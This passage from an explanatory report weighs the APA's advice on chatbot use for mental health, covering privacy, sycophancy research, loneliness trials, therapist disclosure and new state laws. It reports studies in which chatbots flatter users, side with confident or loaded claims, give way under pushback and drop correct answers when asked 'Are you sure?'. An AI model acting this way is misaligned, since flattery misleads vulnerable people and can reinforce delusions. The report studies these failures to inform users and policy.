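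Neither case involved therapy, but a chatbot user would find it hard to argue that Rakoff's reasoning doesn't apply to them. The privilege in *Jaffee* requires a licensed therapist, and a chatbot has no licence. A patient might have a better argument if a therapist had told them to use the chatbot as part of treatment, since Rakoff suggested that the outcome might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. Relying on that argument would be unwise until a court has accepted it.

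In a custody dispute, a parent's message to a chatbot about stopping medication could matter a great deal, and the other parent's lawyer could request it from the parent who wrote it instead of from OpenAI. Deleting the message at that point could hurt that parent's case, because courts can penalise people who destroy evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that conversations with an AI should have similar protection to conversations with a therapist, and acknowledged that they did not.

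Companies may also disclose chats without a court order. OpenAI reserves the right to share personal data with authorities or others to keep its users or the public safe, or if it decides that someone has broken its terms. The profession and state law set the limits on such disclosures by psychologists.

### Promises and enforcement

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six large US chatbot developers in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The researchers studied what the companies tell users, so their results don't show whether the companies follow their policies.

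A still-quoted 2019 review by O'Loughlin, Neary and colleagues found that only 5 of 116 depression apps had acceptable privacy transparency. The reviewers rated 79 of the apps unacceptable, and only about half of the 116 had a privacy policy at all. The review came out three years before ChatGPT and has little bearing on today's large chatbots, which have long and fairly detailed policies. Users today are more likely to have trouble finding the relevant sentence among several help pages, some of which disagree.

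A clear policy also doesn't protect users if the company ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, has brought cases against two mental health services. In 2023, BetterHelp, an online therapy company, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised to keep users' health information private but shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. In 2024, Cerebral, which provides online mental health treatment, agreed to pay more than $7 million over similar allegations. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had passed on the data of nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools on its website and apps.

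Both companies connected patients with human clinicians, so choosing a human over a chatbot doesn't guarantee privacy if a technology company runs the service. The cases also show that the FTC can punish some misuse of data even where HIPAA does not apply, but usually only after the data has been shared. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

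### Can users follow the APA's advice?

The APA advises users to leave out identifying details and limit data sharing. In 2025 it also told them to check privacy policies and settings, request deletion of their data, and be "extremely cautious" about sharing sensitive information. It noted that people may feel they have more privacy with an AI than with a person, even though the company records what they say. The APA wants lawmakers to require the most protective settings by default, which would spare users much of this work.

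The advice about settings is the easiest to follow. A ChatGPT user who wants to ask about medication can take these steps:

- turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls
- start a temporary chat and choose the unpersonalised option
- leave the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons alone
- copy out anything worth showing to a doctor or therapist, since the chat won't appear in the history

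A temporary chat protects privacy but leaves the person without a record to show a therapist, and OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days.

Leaving out identifying details does little to hide users from the company, which has their account. But it can protect them from a contractor who reviews the chat, a lawyer who receives it in a large sample, or a stranger who sees it after a leak. Names, employers, towns and exact dates rarely improve an answer, so users lose little by omitting them.

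Avoiding sensitive information altogether is much harder, because a question about mental health is sensitive by nature. "I have stopped taking my medication" is too vague for a safe answer. Stopping some antidepressants suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety, while stopping lithium can bring back mania. A useful answer depends on the drug, the dose, how long the person took it, when they stopped and how they feel now. A careful user could include those facts and nothing else:

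> Someone took 100 mg of sertraline a day for two years and stopped four days ago. They feel dizzy and irritable. What should they ask a pharmacist or doctor today?

For this question, though, calling the pharmacy is better. The pharmacist can see the prescription, contact the doctor who wrote it and answer for free, and HIPAA covers what the caller says.

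## Do better prompts, time limits and telling a therapist help?

Rewording questions is the best supported of the guide's practical habits. Chatbots agree with users less when asked a neutral question or asked for an independent view. The evidence for limiting use is weaker, because the most relevant trial had people stop using AI for two weeks rather than limit their use. Checking answers with a professional and telling a therapist about the chatbot are sensible, but clinical reasoning supports them more than experiments do.

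| Habit | Support | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Wording a question neutrally | Direct | Replies to single messages |
| Asking for other perspectives | Direct | Single messages, and standing instructions over five replies |
| Asking for several options | None found | |
| Asking for "evidence-based" strategies | Indirect | Instructions to be accurate |
| Limiting use | Indirect | Giving up AI for two weeks |
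| Checking with a professional | None found for its effect | How many users see a professional afterwards |
| Telling a therapist | None found for its effect | How many users tell anyone |

"Direct" means that researchers tested something very like the habit. But the experiments on wording measured only what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone made a better decision or felt better a week later.

### Neutral questions and requests for disagreement

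In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They took 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as ten statements of the same idea or its opposite, then sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

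The models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions. Sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale, when users made statements, and it rose as the user sounded more certain. "I believe" drew more sycophancy than a plain statement, and "I am convinced" drew more still.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. Telling the chatbot not to be sycophantic lowered the score by 0.62 on the scale of their statistical model, and having it turn the statement into a question before answering lowered it by 0.97. The largest reduction, 1.68, came from having a second model rewrite the statement, so that the model giving the answer received only the question.

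This suggests that users should leave their own opinion out completely. Phrasing the message as a question isn't enough, since Parikh found that models agreed with users more, even when asked a neutral question, if the user had already announced a choice. Starting a new chat helps, although a chatbot with memory may still use the earlier opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, gives similar advice but notes that the researchers used artificial prompts and single replies.

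Asking for an independent view also helps, though less in personal conflicts. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, added one line to messages about people's lives and measured how often nine open-weight models sided with the user. Some messages were loaded statements, such as a claim that a man only wanted another excuse to lecture the writer. Others, as in Cheng's study, were Reddit posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The table shows how much the rate of siding with the user changed, in percentage points.

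| Line added to the message | Loaded statements | Posts by people in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22 | +15 |
| Mentions distress | −1 | +5 |
| Asks for an independent judgement | −20 | −4 |

With loaded statements, asking the models for independence reduced agreement about as much as asking for reassurance increased it. This had much less effect with the Reddit posts, which are closer to what people bring to a chatbot after a fight with a partner. The models were fairly small and mostly old, so the figures may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

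*SWAY* (2026), another study of sycophancy, found that simply telling models not to be sycophantic had no effect on some and made others worse. Having a model reason through the opposite case was more reliable, and brought sycophancy close to zero in most models. But one Claude Haiku model's answers, which already leaned slightly against users, leaned further against them, moving from −0.08 to −0.37 on a scale where zero is neutral.

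The person in the earlier dispute with a sister could try this themselves by asking, "Suppose my sister meant well at those dinners. What would you tell me then?" If the chatbot answers both versions with equal confidence, its first answer depended heavily on how the user told the story.

None of these experiments tested the guide's suggestion to ask for several options. A list gives the user something to compare, but a chatbot can slant it by describing the user's favourite most warmly.

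### Does the effect last?

A better first question may not help much later in a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a model play users who repeated requests, pushed back or appealed to their own experience over five messages. Without special instructions, eight recent chatbots were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Of the failures the grading software cited, 94% came after the first reply.

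The researchers then added an instruction before the conversation telling the chatbot to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models and stayed low for all five replies, but the models often became cold, ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their feelings. A third instruction asked for both accuracy and warmth. The table shows the share of conversations that failed each test.

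| Instruction | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |

The ordinary rates are probably higher than those in everyday use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that had already made another model fail. They also tuned the combined instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, a user who asks only for bluntness may get a reply that is correct but hard to take in, which is a poor result for someone who is upset, and asking for both honesty and kindness takes no extra effort.

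Many chatbots let people save standing instructions in their settings, which is the closest an ordinary user can get to what Pulipaka and colleagues tested. Asking "what am I overlooking?" once is a weaker measure, and its effect may fade as the conversation continues. The five-reply test was also short compared with the 25 turns that Tang and colleagues used, over which models increasingly gave in. Nobody appears to have tested whether a standing instruction would keep working over the hundreds of messages that some people exchange with a chatbot as they become delusional.

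Iftikhar, who led the Brown study, cautions that a prompt guides a model's output without changing the underlying model. Even the trained counsellors in that study couldn't eliminate the problems with prompts, so an ordinary user can't expect to do so with one well-chosen sentence.

### Asking for "evidence-based" advice

The phrase "evidence-based" could improve an answer or only make it sound more scientific. None of the experiments above tested it. The accuracy instruction in *FIGS* made the chatbots stick to the facts more often and sound more detached, but it covered the model's behavior throughout the conversation, which is a much bigger change than adding two words to a question.

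Asking for "evidence-based" advice probably works best when a well-known treatment exists. Someone who asks for evidence-based ways to worry less may get "worry time", a CBT technique that confines worrying to a set period each day. The model's training data will have included many descriptions of it. For a rarer problem, the same request may produce advice that sounds scientific but has little research behind it. Users can ask the chatbot which therapy a technique comes from, then look it up or show it to a clinician.

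### Time, loneliness and dependence

Much of the worry about heavy chatbot use comes from a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or use one of two voice versions, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people.

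This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, because participants chose how much time to spend. Lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that only partly solves the problem. Suppose a man isn't lonely on the first day, but his partner leaves him in the second week. By the fourth week he is lonely and talks to the chatbot every evening. In the data he looks like a heavy user whom the chatbot made lonelier, but the breakup caused both his loneliness and his heavy use.

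The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain either change.

A better test is to take AI away from randomly chosen users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Their general well-being didn't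 change.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. So even practical use may replace small interactions that keep people from feeling alone.

This result calls for some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers offered $80 for completing two weeks without AI but $5.71 for completing one day. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group. The trial also tested giving up AI, which the guide doesn't recommend for anyone. However, people who had used ChatGPT for more time each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which supports the APA's decision not to set a limit in minutes.

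Trials that give people a chatbot have mostly found little lasting effect on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a later review, says the study had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming. But *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people in a week-long study felt less lonely after each daily session. These results are compatible, because a chat can relieve loneliness for a short time without making someone less lonely weeks later.

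The topic of a conversation may matter as much as its length. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss emotional subjects or politics with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Emotional conversations raised people's reliance on the AI by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with political ones, and the gap widened during the month. The researchers also made some versions of the AI act friendlier and try harder to build a relationship. Users of those versions were sadder when conversations ended, but four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

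*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a five-minute talk with an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose AI next time, even if they had asked for a human. The researchers also analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same 981-person trial. Daily conversations moved people's preferences for whom to confide in towards AI and away from humans, but only when the topics were personal. These shifts are a reason to watch for the habit the guide warns about, relying on a chatbot as the main source of comfort.

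Few studies last longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being and less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study also didn't randomly assign who used the product heavily, so something else, such as a breakup, could have led to both heavier use and lower well-being.

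*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that people judge their own chatbot use by how often they turn to it and whether that is changing. These may be better signs of dependence than the length of each session. A student who used to ask for help once a week and now opens the app after every awkward conversation has more reason for concern than one who had a single two-hour chat.

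The guide gives less advice on how to cut down. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), users described deleting the app or their account, which worked for some and failed for others. Some did better by replacing the chatbot with other people. Those who had talked to fictional characters joined fan communities, and others contacted old friends. These are personal accounts, so they can't show which method works best.

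### Checking the answer

In KFF's survey, fewer than half of the adults who had sought mental health advice from AI followed up with a mental health professional. This is at best a rough measure of how many checked the advice, because people can see a therapist without mentioning what the chatbot said, or check a claim with a pharmacist or a reliable website instead.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. So users do judge the advice they get, but this doesn't protect them when a chatbot gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer.

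Asking a chatbot to check its own answer is a poor substitute for asking a professional. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work showing that adding "Are you sure?" can make a model change a correct answer. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer changes after that question. The user has learned that the chatbot is unreliable on this topic, but would still need to ask someone like a pharmacist to find out which answer is right.

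### Telling a therapist

Patients can't rely on a therapist to notice their chatbot use. McBain and colleagues found that most young users had told nobody about it. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports the team's warning that clinicians may therefore be unaware of influential or inaccurate advice patients have received.

In an APA article for clinicians, Abrams makes therapists responsible for raising the subject of chatbot use. According to Sentio, Abrams adapted the advice from a recent paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*, apparently one by Saba and Weeks that Rula also lists. Once a patient says they use a chatbot, the therapist should ask what for, since it can serve as a confidant, a relationship coach, a journal or a way to practise skills. A patient who confides in a chatbot may be missing something that a patient who uses it for breathing exercises has.

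The therapist asks about problems only after that, and with the patient's permission: "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?" The therapist can also teach the patient to write prompts that challenge an unhelpful thought. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide for doctors, adds that doctors should find out whether the chatbot is supplementing professional care or replacing it.

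Some therapists are only beginning to do this. Michigan Public spoke to Cami Winkelspecht, a Delaware psychologist who works mainly with children and adolescents. Winkelspecht was considering adding questions about AI to the form for new clients, and welcomed the sample questions in Saba's work.

No trial appears to have compared patients who tell their therapist about a chatbot with patients who don't, but the reasoning for telling them is good. If a client asks ChatGPT for reassurance 20 times a night, that habit is part of the problem, and a therapist who knows about it can treat it. In a radio report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), Tom Insel says discussing chatbot use also gives clinicians a chance to explain the risks of using a chatbot like a therapist.

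Patients can bring the chatbot's output to therapy. Jolicoeur (2026), reporting for the Boston radio station WBUR, describes Suzi Sanford, who asked Claude for an overview of their chats since her last therapy session to help her remember what to raise. This fits the guide's advice about preparing for appointments. But if a chatbot has been agreeing with someone, its summary may have the same slant, so a therapist could learn more from one or two of the original exchanges.

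### Who can follow the advice?

The habits the guide recommends are hardest to follow when people are distressed. A woman who wakes at two in the morning, sure that her friends hate her, is unlikely to remove her assumptions from her prompt, ask for several options and compare them with research. She will probably type "please tell me they don't all hate me", which is a request for reassurance, the type of wording that raised agreement most in Huang and colleagues' tests. The reply will be fluent and kind, and she will have little reason to question it.

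Some conditions make this even harder. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) points out that people with eating disorders may ask a chatbot about what they have eaten, how they look or whether a behaviour is acceptable. The assumption they most need to question may be the one that feels most obviously true to them. ADAA thinks even clinicians need to know more than that AI can be sycophantic, and should learn how it interacts with each condition.

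People can take some of these steps in advance. While calm, the woman could save a standing instruction asking the chatbot to be kind but to question her conclusions, and put a friend's number and a crisis line in her phone. Software could handle more of the steps, as in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, where the best remedy rewrote statements automatically.

Cohen reports that 137 million Americans lived in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals as of December 2025, and for many of them a chatbot is easier to reach than a therapist. That is a reason to give people imperfect advice rather than tell them not to use chatbots for mental health at all, although telling them not to would be simpler and nobody could mistake it for permission.

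Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* follows an approach it calls harm reduction, a public health term for making a risky habit less dangerous when people are likely to continue it. It advises students against using AI for emotional support, diagnosis or treatment. It suggests lower-risk uses, such as tracking habits or getting general guidance they might ask a friend for, and tells them to discuss their AI use with their mental health provider.

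The suggestion to tell a therapist about chatbot use is hard to combine with a ban. A patient who has heard that chatbots are forbidden has one more reason to keep quiet about using one, and a therapist who doesn't know about it can't ask what the chatbot has been saying.

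## What does the APA ask of companies and lawmakers, and what have they done?

The American Psychological Association wants companies to make chatbots less flattering, less human-like and safer in a crisis. It wants lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, to protect privacy by default and to require independent testing before children use a product. By late 2026, several states had made some of these recommendations law, mostly for minors, and companies had added protections for teenagers. Congress had passed no law on AI therapy, and no federal agency had resolved the mismatch between what chatbots are sold for and what people use them for.

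Companies pay to have their mental health products evaluated under the APA's badge program, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with the APA on young people and AI.

### The demands

The guide tells users how to protect themselves, but in 2025 the APA argued that the burden "should not fall on those who are already the most vulnerable". It asked developers to tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to an AI, limit sycophancy, make chatbots seem less human and prompt people to take breaks. It also asked for rigorously tested ways to direct people in crisis to human services such as the 988 lifeline, and for independent researchers to have access to company data.

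The APA wants outside auditors to check safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release, but only for models "intended for wellness or mental health support". OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt because it is not intended for that. The APA's requests to lawmakers are broader, and include standards for every kind of tool that people use for mental health, whatever its maker intended, and independent testing of any AI system that children can use.

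The APA had been lobbying for some of this before the advisory. The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that in February 2025 Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, told a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) panel about court cases involving two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. Prinstein testified to a Senate subcommittee that September (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

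The table matches the main demands with the closest law or government action in late 2026.

| The APA's demand | Closest law or action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | New York: at the start and every three hours. Utah: before use, after seven days away and when asked | In force |
| Stop chatbots posing as licensed professionals | Bans in Nevada, Tennessee and California | In force |
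| Limit sycophancy and human-like features | New York: ban on both for users under 18 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Build tested crisis pathways | New York and California: companies must have a crisis protocol | In force |
| Independent audits | California: audit of compliance with child safety rules | Signed September 2026 |
| Independent testing before release to minors | California: the company assesses the risks itself | Signed September 2026 |
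| Privacy by default | Utah: no selling of users' health information. California: memory off by default for children, with exceptions from age 16 | Utah in force; California signed September 2026 |
| Close gaps in oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Pilot program for selected devices | General-purpose chatbots still outside |

### State laws on AI therapy

National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) lists eight states with laws specifically on AI and psychotherapy. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) lists six. It omits Colorado and Maine, probably because it includes only laws that Moen could read in an official text.

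Illinois has one of the strictest state laws on AI therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont also require therapy to come from a qualified professional.

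Illinois went further than the APA had asked. The APA wanted a ban on chatbots that pose as professionals, but it accepts chatbots as a supplement to therapy. In Illinois, psychologists who give a patient a chatbot such as Kai to talk to between sessions could be breaking the law, even if they supervise every conversation.

Yet the same law may not apply to ChatGPT. It exempts self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to offer therapy, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies. If a court agreed, people could keep using ChatGPT as a therapist, while a company that had tested its chatbot in a trial and involved clinicians might have to leave the state. That would widen the gap between chatbots' stated purpose and their actual use, which the APA wants lawmakers to close.

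Nevada's law has a similar limit. The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025) bars AI providers from claiming or implying that their systems can provide mental health care. According to Moen, it also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide such care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. A company can argue that this ban doesn't cover its general-purpose chatbot because the chatbot wasn't programmed specifically for mental health care.

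Tennessee bans only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Moen reports that people there can also sue under consumer protection law, which the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws do not provide for. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that California's existing rules against implying a health care licence have applied to AI companies since 1 January 2026. These bans most closely match what the APA asked for. They address a real deception, but a chatbot that never claims a licence can still give bad advice.

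Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and may not sell users' health information or target advertisements based on what users type. A company that files a safety policy gains a defence if the state takes action against it. Of the eight laws, Utah's is the closest to the APA's view that chatbots can support care, though its penalties of up to $2,500 per violation are the smallest that Moen lists.

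Colorado bars companies from presenting AI as a therapist. From January 2027 it will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. That ban could conflict with the APA's 2025 request that lawmakers create ways for insurers to pay for AI tools that add to existing care, if Colorado's regulators count a therapist-supervised chatbot as AI psychotherapy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 903, as too broad.

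### State laws on companion chatbots

A larger group of laws covers "companion" chatbots, which can keep up something like a relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws in September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

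Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends on their definitions. New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". OpenAI could say that it designed ChatGPT for other things. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which comes much closer to regulating how people use ChatGPT.

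The twelve laws commonly deal with disclosure, crisis protocols, minors and false claims of professional status. Disclosure is the easiest for a company to provide but probably has the least effect, since flattery worked just as well in Cheng and colleagues' experiments when people thought it came from an AI. Most users who see a notice every three hours already know they are talking to an AI, though the notice may matter more to a child or to someone who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious.

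California added much more detailed rules for children when Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children can use, a company must assess the risks and document how it will reduce them. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

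The APA's guide avoids fixed limits, but California may be right to set one for children, because software can enforce a numerical limit even though it can't tell whether a child is missing football practice.

The law also requires an independent audit of whether companies comply, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report. That falls short of the APA's demand, because the company itself assesses the danger before release and has an obvious reason to find its own product safe enough to launch.

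New York has gone furthest on sycophancy. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that will bar companion chatbots from using twelve features with minors from 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) reports that these include "flattery or sycophancy", claims to be human or to have feelings, and encouraging a child to keep secrets or withdraw from people. The state attorney general can sue, and a court could order a company to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

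The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. "That was brave of you" could be flattery or a decent reply to a teenager who has just told a teacher about bullying. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the wording does not make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. Different tests of sycophancy also give conflicting results, which could make a violation hard to prove.

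New York's limits on memory bar a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session. The APA also wants developers to limit memory, so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. But a chatbot that cannot use Monday's conversation about suicide may fail to flag Thursday's request for help with a goodbye letter. If the law allows it, companies will need a way to keep such warnings available for safety without using them to make the chatbot seem like a friend.

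These laws protect adults much less than children. The limits on flattery, memory and hours apply only to children, unless a company in California chooses to treat all users as children. No state law described here would stop a chatbot from flattering an adult who is becoming delusional.

### Congress and the federal agencies

There was no federal statute on AI therapy as of 25 October 2026, according to Moen. TechTarget's *Comfort, affordability top drivers of digital mental health tool use* reported that the American Medical Association asked Congress in April to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. But the bills that have moved furthest concern children's safety online.

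The House passed one of these, the KIDS Act, by 266 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. The Senate's competing bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as suicidal behaviour and eating disorders in minors. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* explains that the House replaced this duty of care with a requirement to have reasonable policies. The Senate bill's main sponsors refuse to support a law without the duty. Senator Rand Paul, who thinks it would push platforms to remove lawful speech, blocked an attempt to pass the bill quickly before the November elections.

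Another proposal, the SAFE KIDS Act, deals directly with chatbots. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it on 23 June to set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Meanwhile, President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, and a December 2025 executive order promised a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

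The FDA has done little about the products that concern the APA most. In July 2026 it selected participants for TEMPO, a pilot program for digital health devices, which National Law Review reports involves an AI device for certain Medicare treatments. The pilot may help a company that wants to sell a chatbot as a treatment, but it does not address chatbots that make no medical claim. The FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care when the Government Accountability Office reported in November.

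The FTC can already act against deception, as it did with BetterHelp and Cerebral, but its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots placed no new duties on companies. States can act similarly under their own consumer protection laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### What companies have done

OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) describes its study mode, quiet hours, and alerts to parents about high-risk conversations. Software moves users it estimates to be under 18 into this restricted version, whether or not they asked for it.

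Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* reported that Meta would notify parents if a child discussed self-harm with its chatbot, and that Anthropic requires users to enter a birthday showing they are over 18. According to the article, teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or connect a parent's account. Age prediction helps when users give a false age, but if it misjudges them from their writing, adults may lose features and teenagers may lose protection.

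In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI accepts that responsibility for safety should not fall primarily on parents or young people, which is almost the APA's argument. OpenAI has adopted several of the APA's less costly demands, such as break reminders and links to local crisis services. But reminders do not show whether a product is safe, and the APA also asked for outside audits and access to data.

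OpenAI has paid for outside research. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for work on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). In September 2026 it offered another $5 million for research on teenagers. OpenAI promises to judge those proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, even if the results are unfavourable to AI companies, but it may also prefer projects that involve ChatGPT.

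In an essay published by UC Riverside (2025), scientists who study developmental psychology and AI dismissed the earlier grants as a small "fig leaf." SmarterArticles objects to the timing of the later ones, because applications opened three weeks after ChatGPT for Teens began rolling out. The APA asked for independent testing before release, which grants awarded afterwards cannot provide, though OpenAI may have tested the product privately and some effects on development take years to appear.

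### The badge program

The APA offers to evaluate companies' digital mental health products. APA Labs launched its Digital Badge Program in July 2025 to help people tell which products are reliable and safe, according to Healthcare Innovation's *APA Labs Badge Program to Assess Digital Mental Health Tools* (2025). The program covers products from wellness apps to regulated treatments, including those that use AI. Its public library opened with six tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *APA launches resource library for trusted digital mental health tools*.

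APA Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an evaluation with over 450 criteria in six areas, including evidence, safety, privacy and usability. Assessors from a partner organisation, ORCHA, read the company's documents and try the product. To earn a bronze, silver or gold badge in an area, a product must meet 90% of the criteria that apply to it and every criterion that APA Labs treats as non-negotiable. The lowest of the six badges becomes the overall badge, so a high badge for privacy cannot make up for a low one for evidence.

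Companies pay a fee before the evaluation starts. APA Labs does not publish the amount on that page, but it says any surplus supports its parent body, APA Services, in advancing the interests of "psychology and psychologists". APA Services is a separate organisation from the APA, with a tax status meant for trade and professional associations.

Tanya Carlson, who runs APA Labs, could not recall any applicant that had ultimately failed to earn a badge by July 2026. In *Evaluating the Evidence Base for New Mental Health Tech With APA Labs*, Spichak (2026) reports her explanation that companies receive a list of their product's weaknesses and fix enough of them to qualify. Such a record could mean that the program improves products, which Carlson considers a big win. It could also mean that the standard is low or that only strong companies apply. Publishing each product's first and final scores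 would help readers decide between these explanations.

APA Labs says that a badge is not an endorsement and does not guarantee that a product works, but most people who see a gold badge with the APA's initials on it will not read that disclaimer. In its form for applicants, APA Labs also invites companies to use the badge to "build trust, boost credibility, and increase visibility".

Kai, the chatbot tested on Israeli students, has a gold badge, according to its maker's release on PR Newswire. APA Labs describes gold as a sign of high impact and low risk, but in June Evans told Scientific American that nothing on the market was good enough. Evans may have been talking about support without a professional, while Kai's maker presents the chatbot as help between sessions. A patient choosing an app would still struggle to know which message to follow.

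### The work with OpenAI

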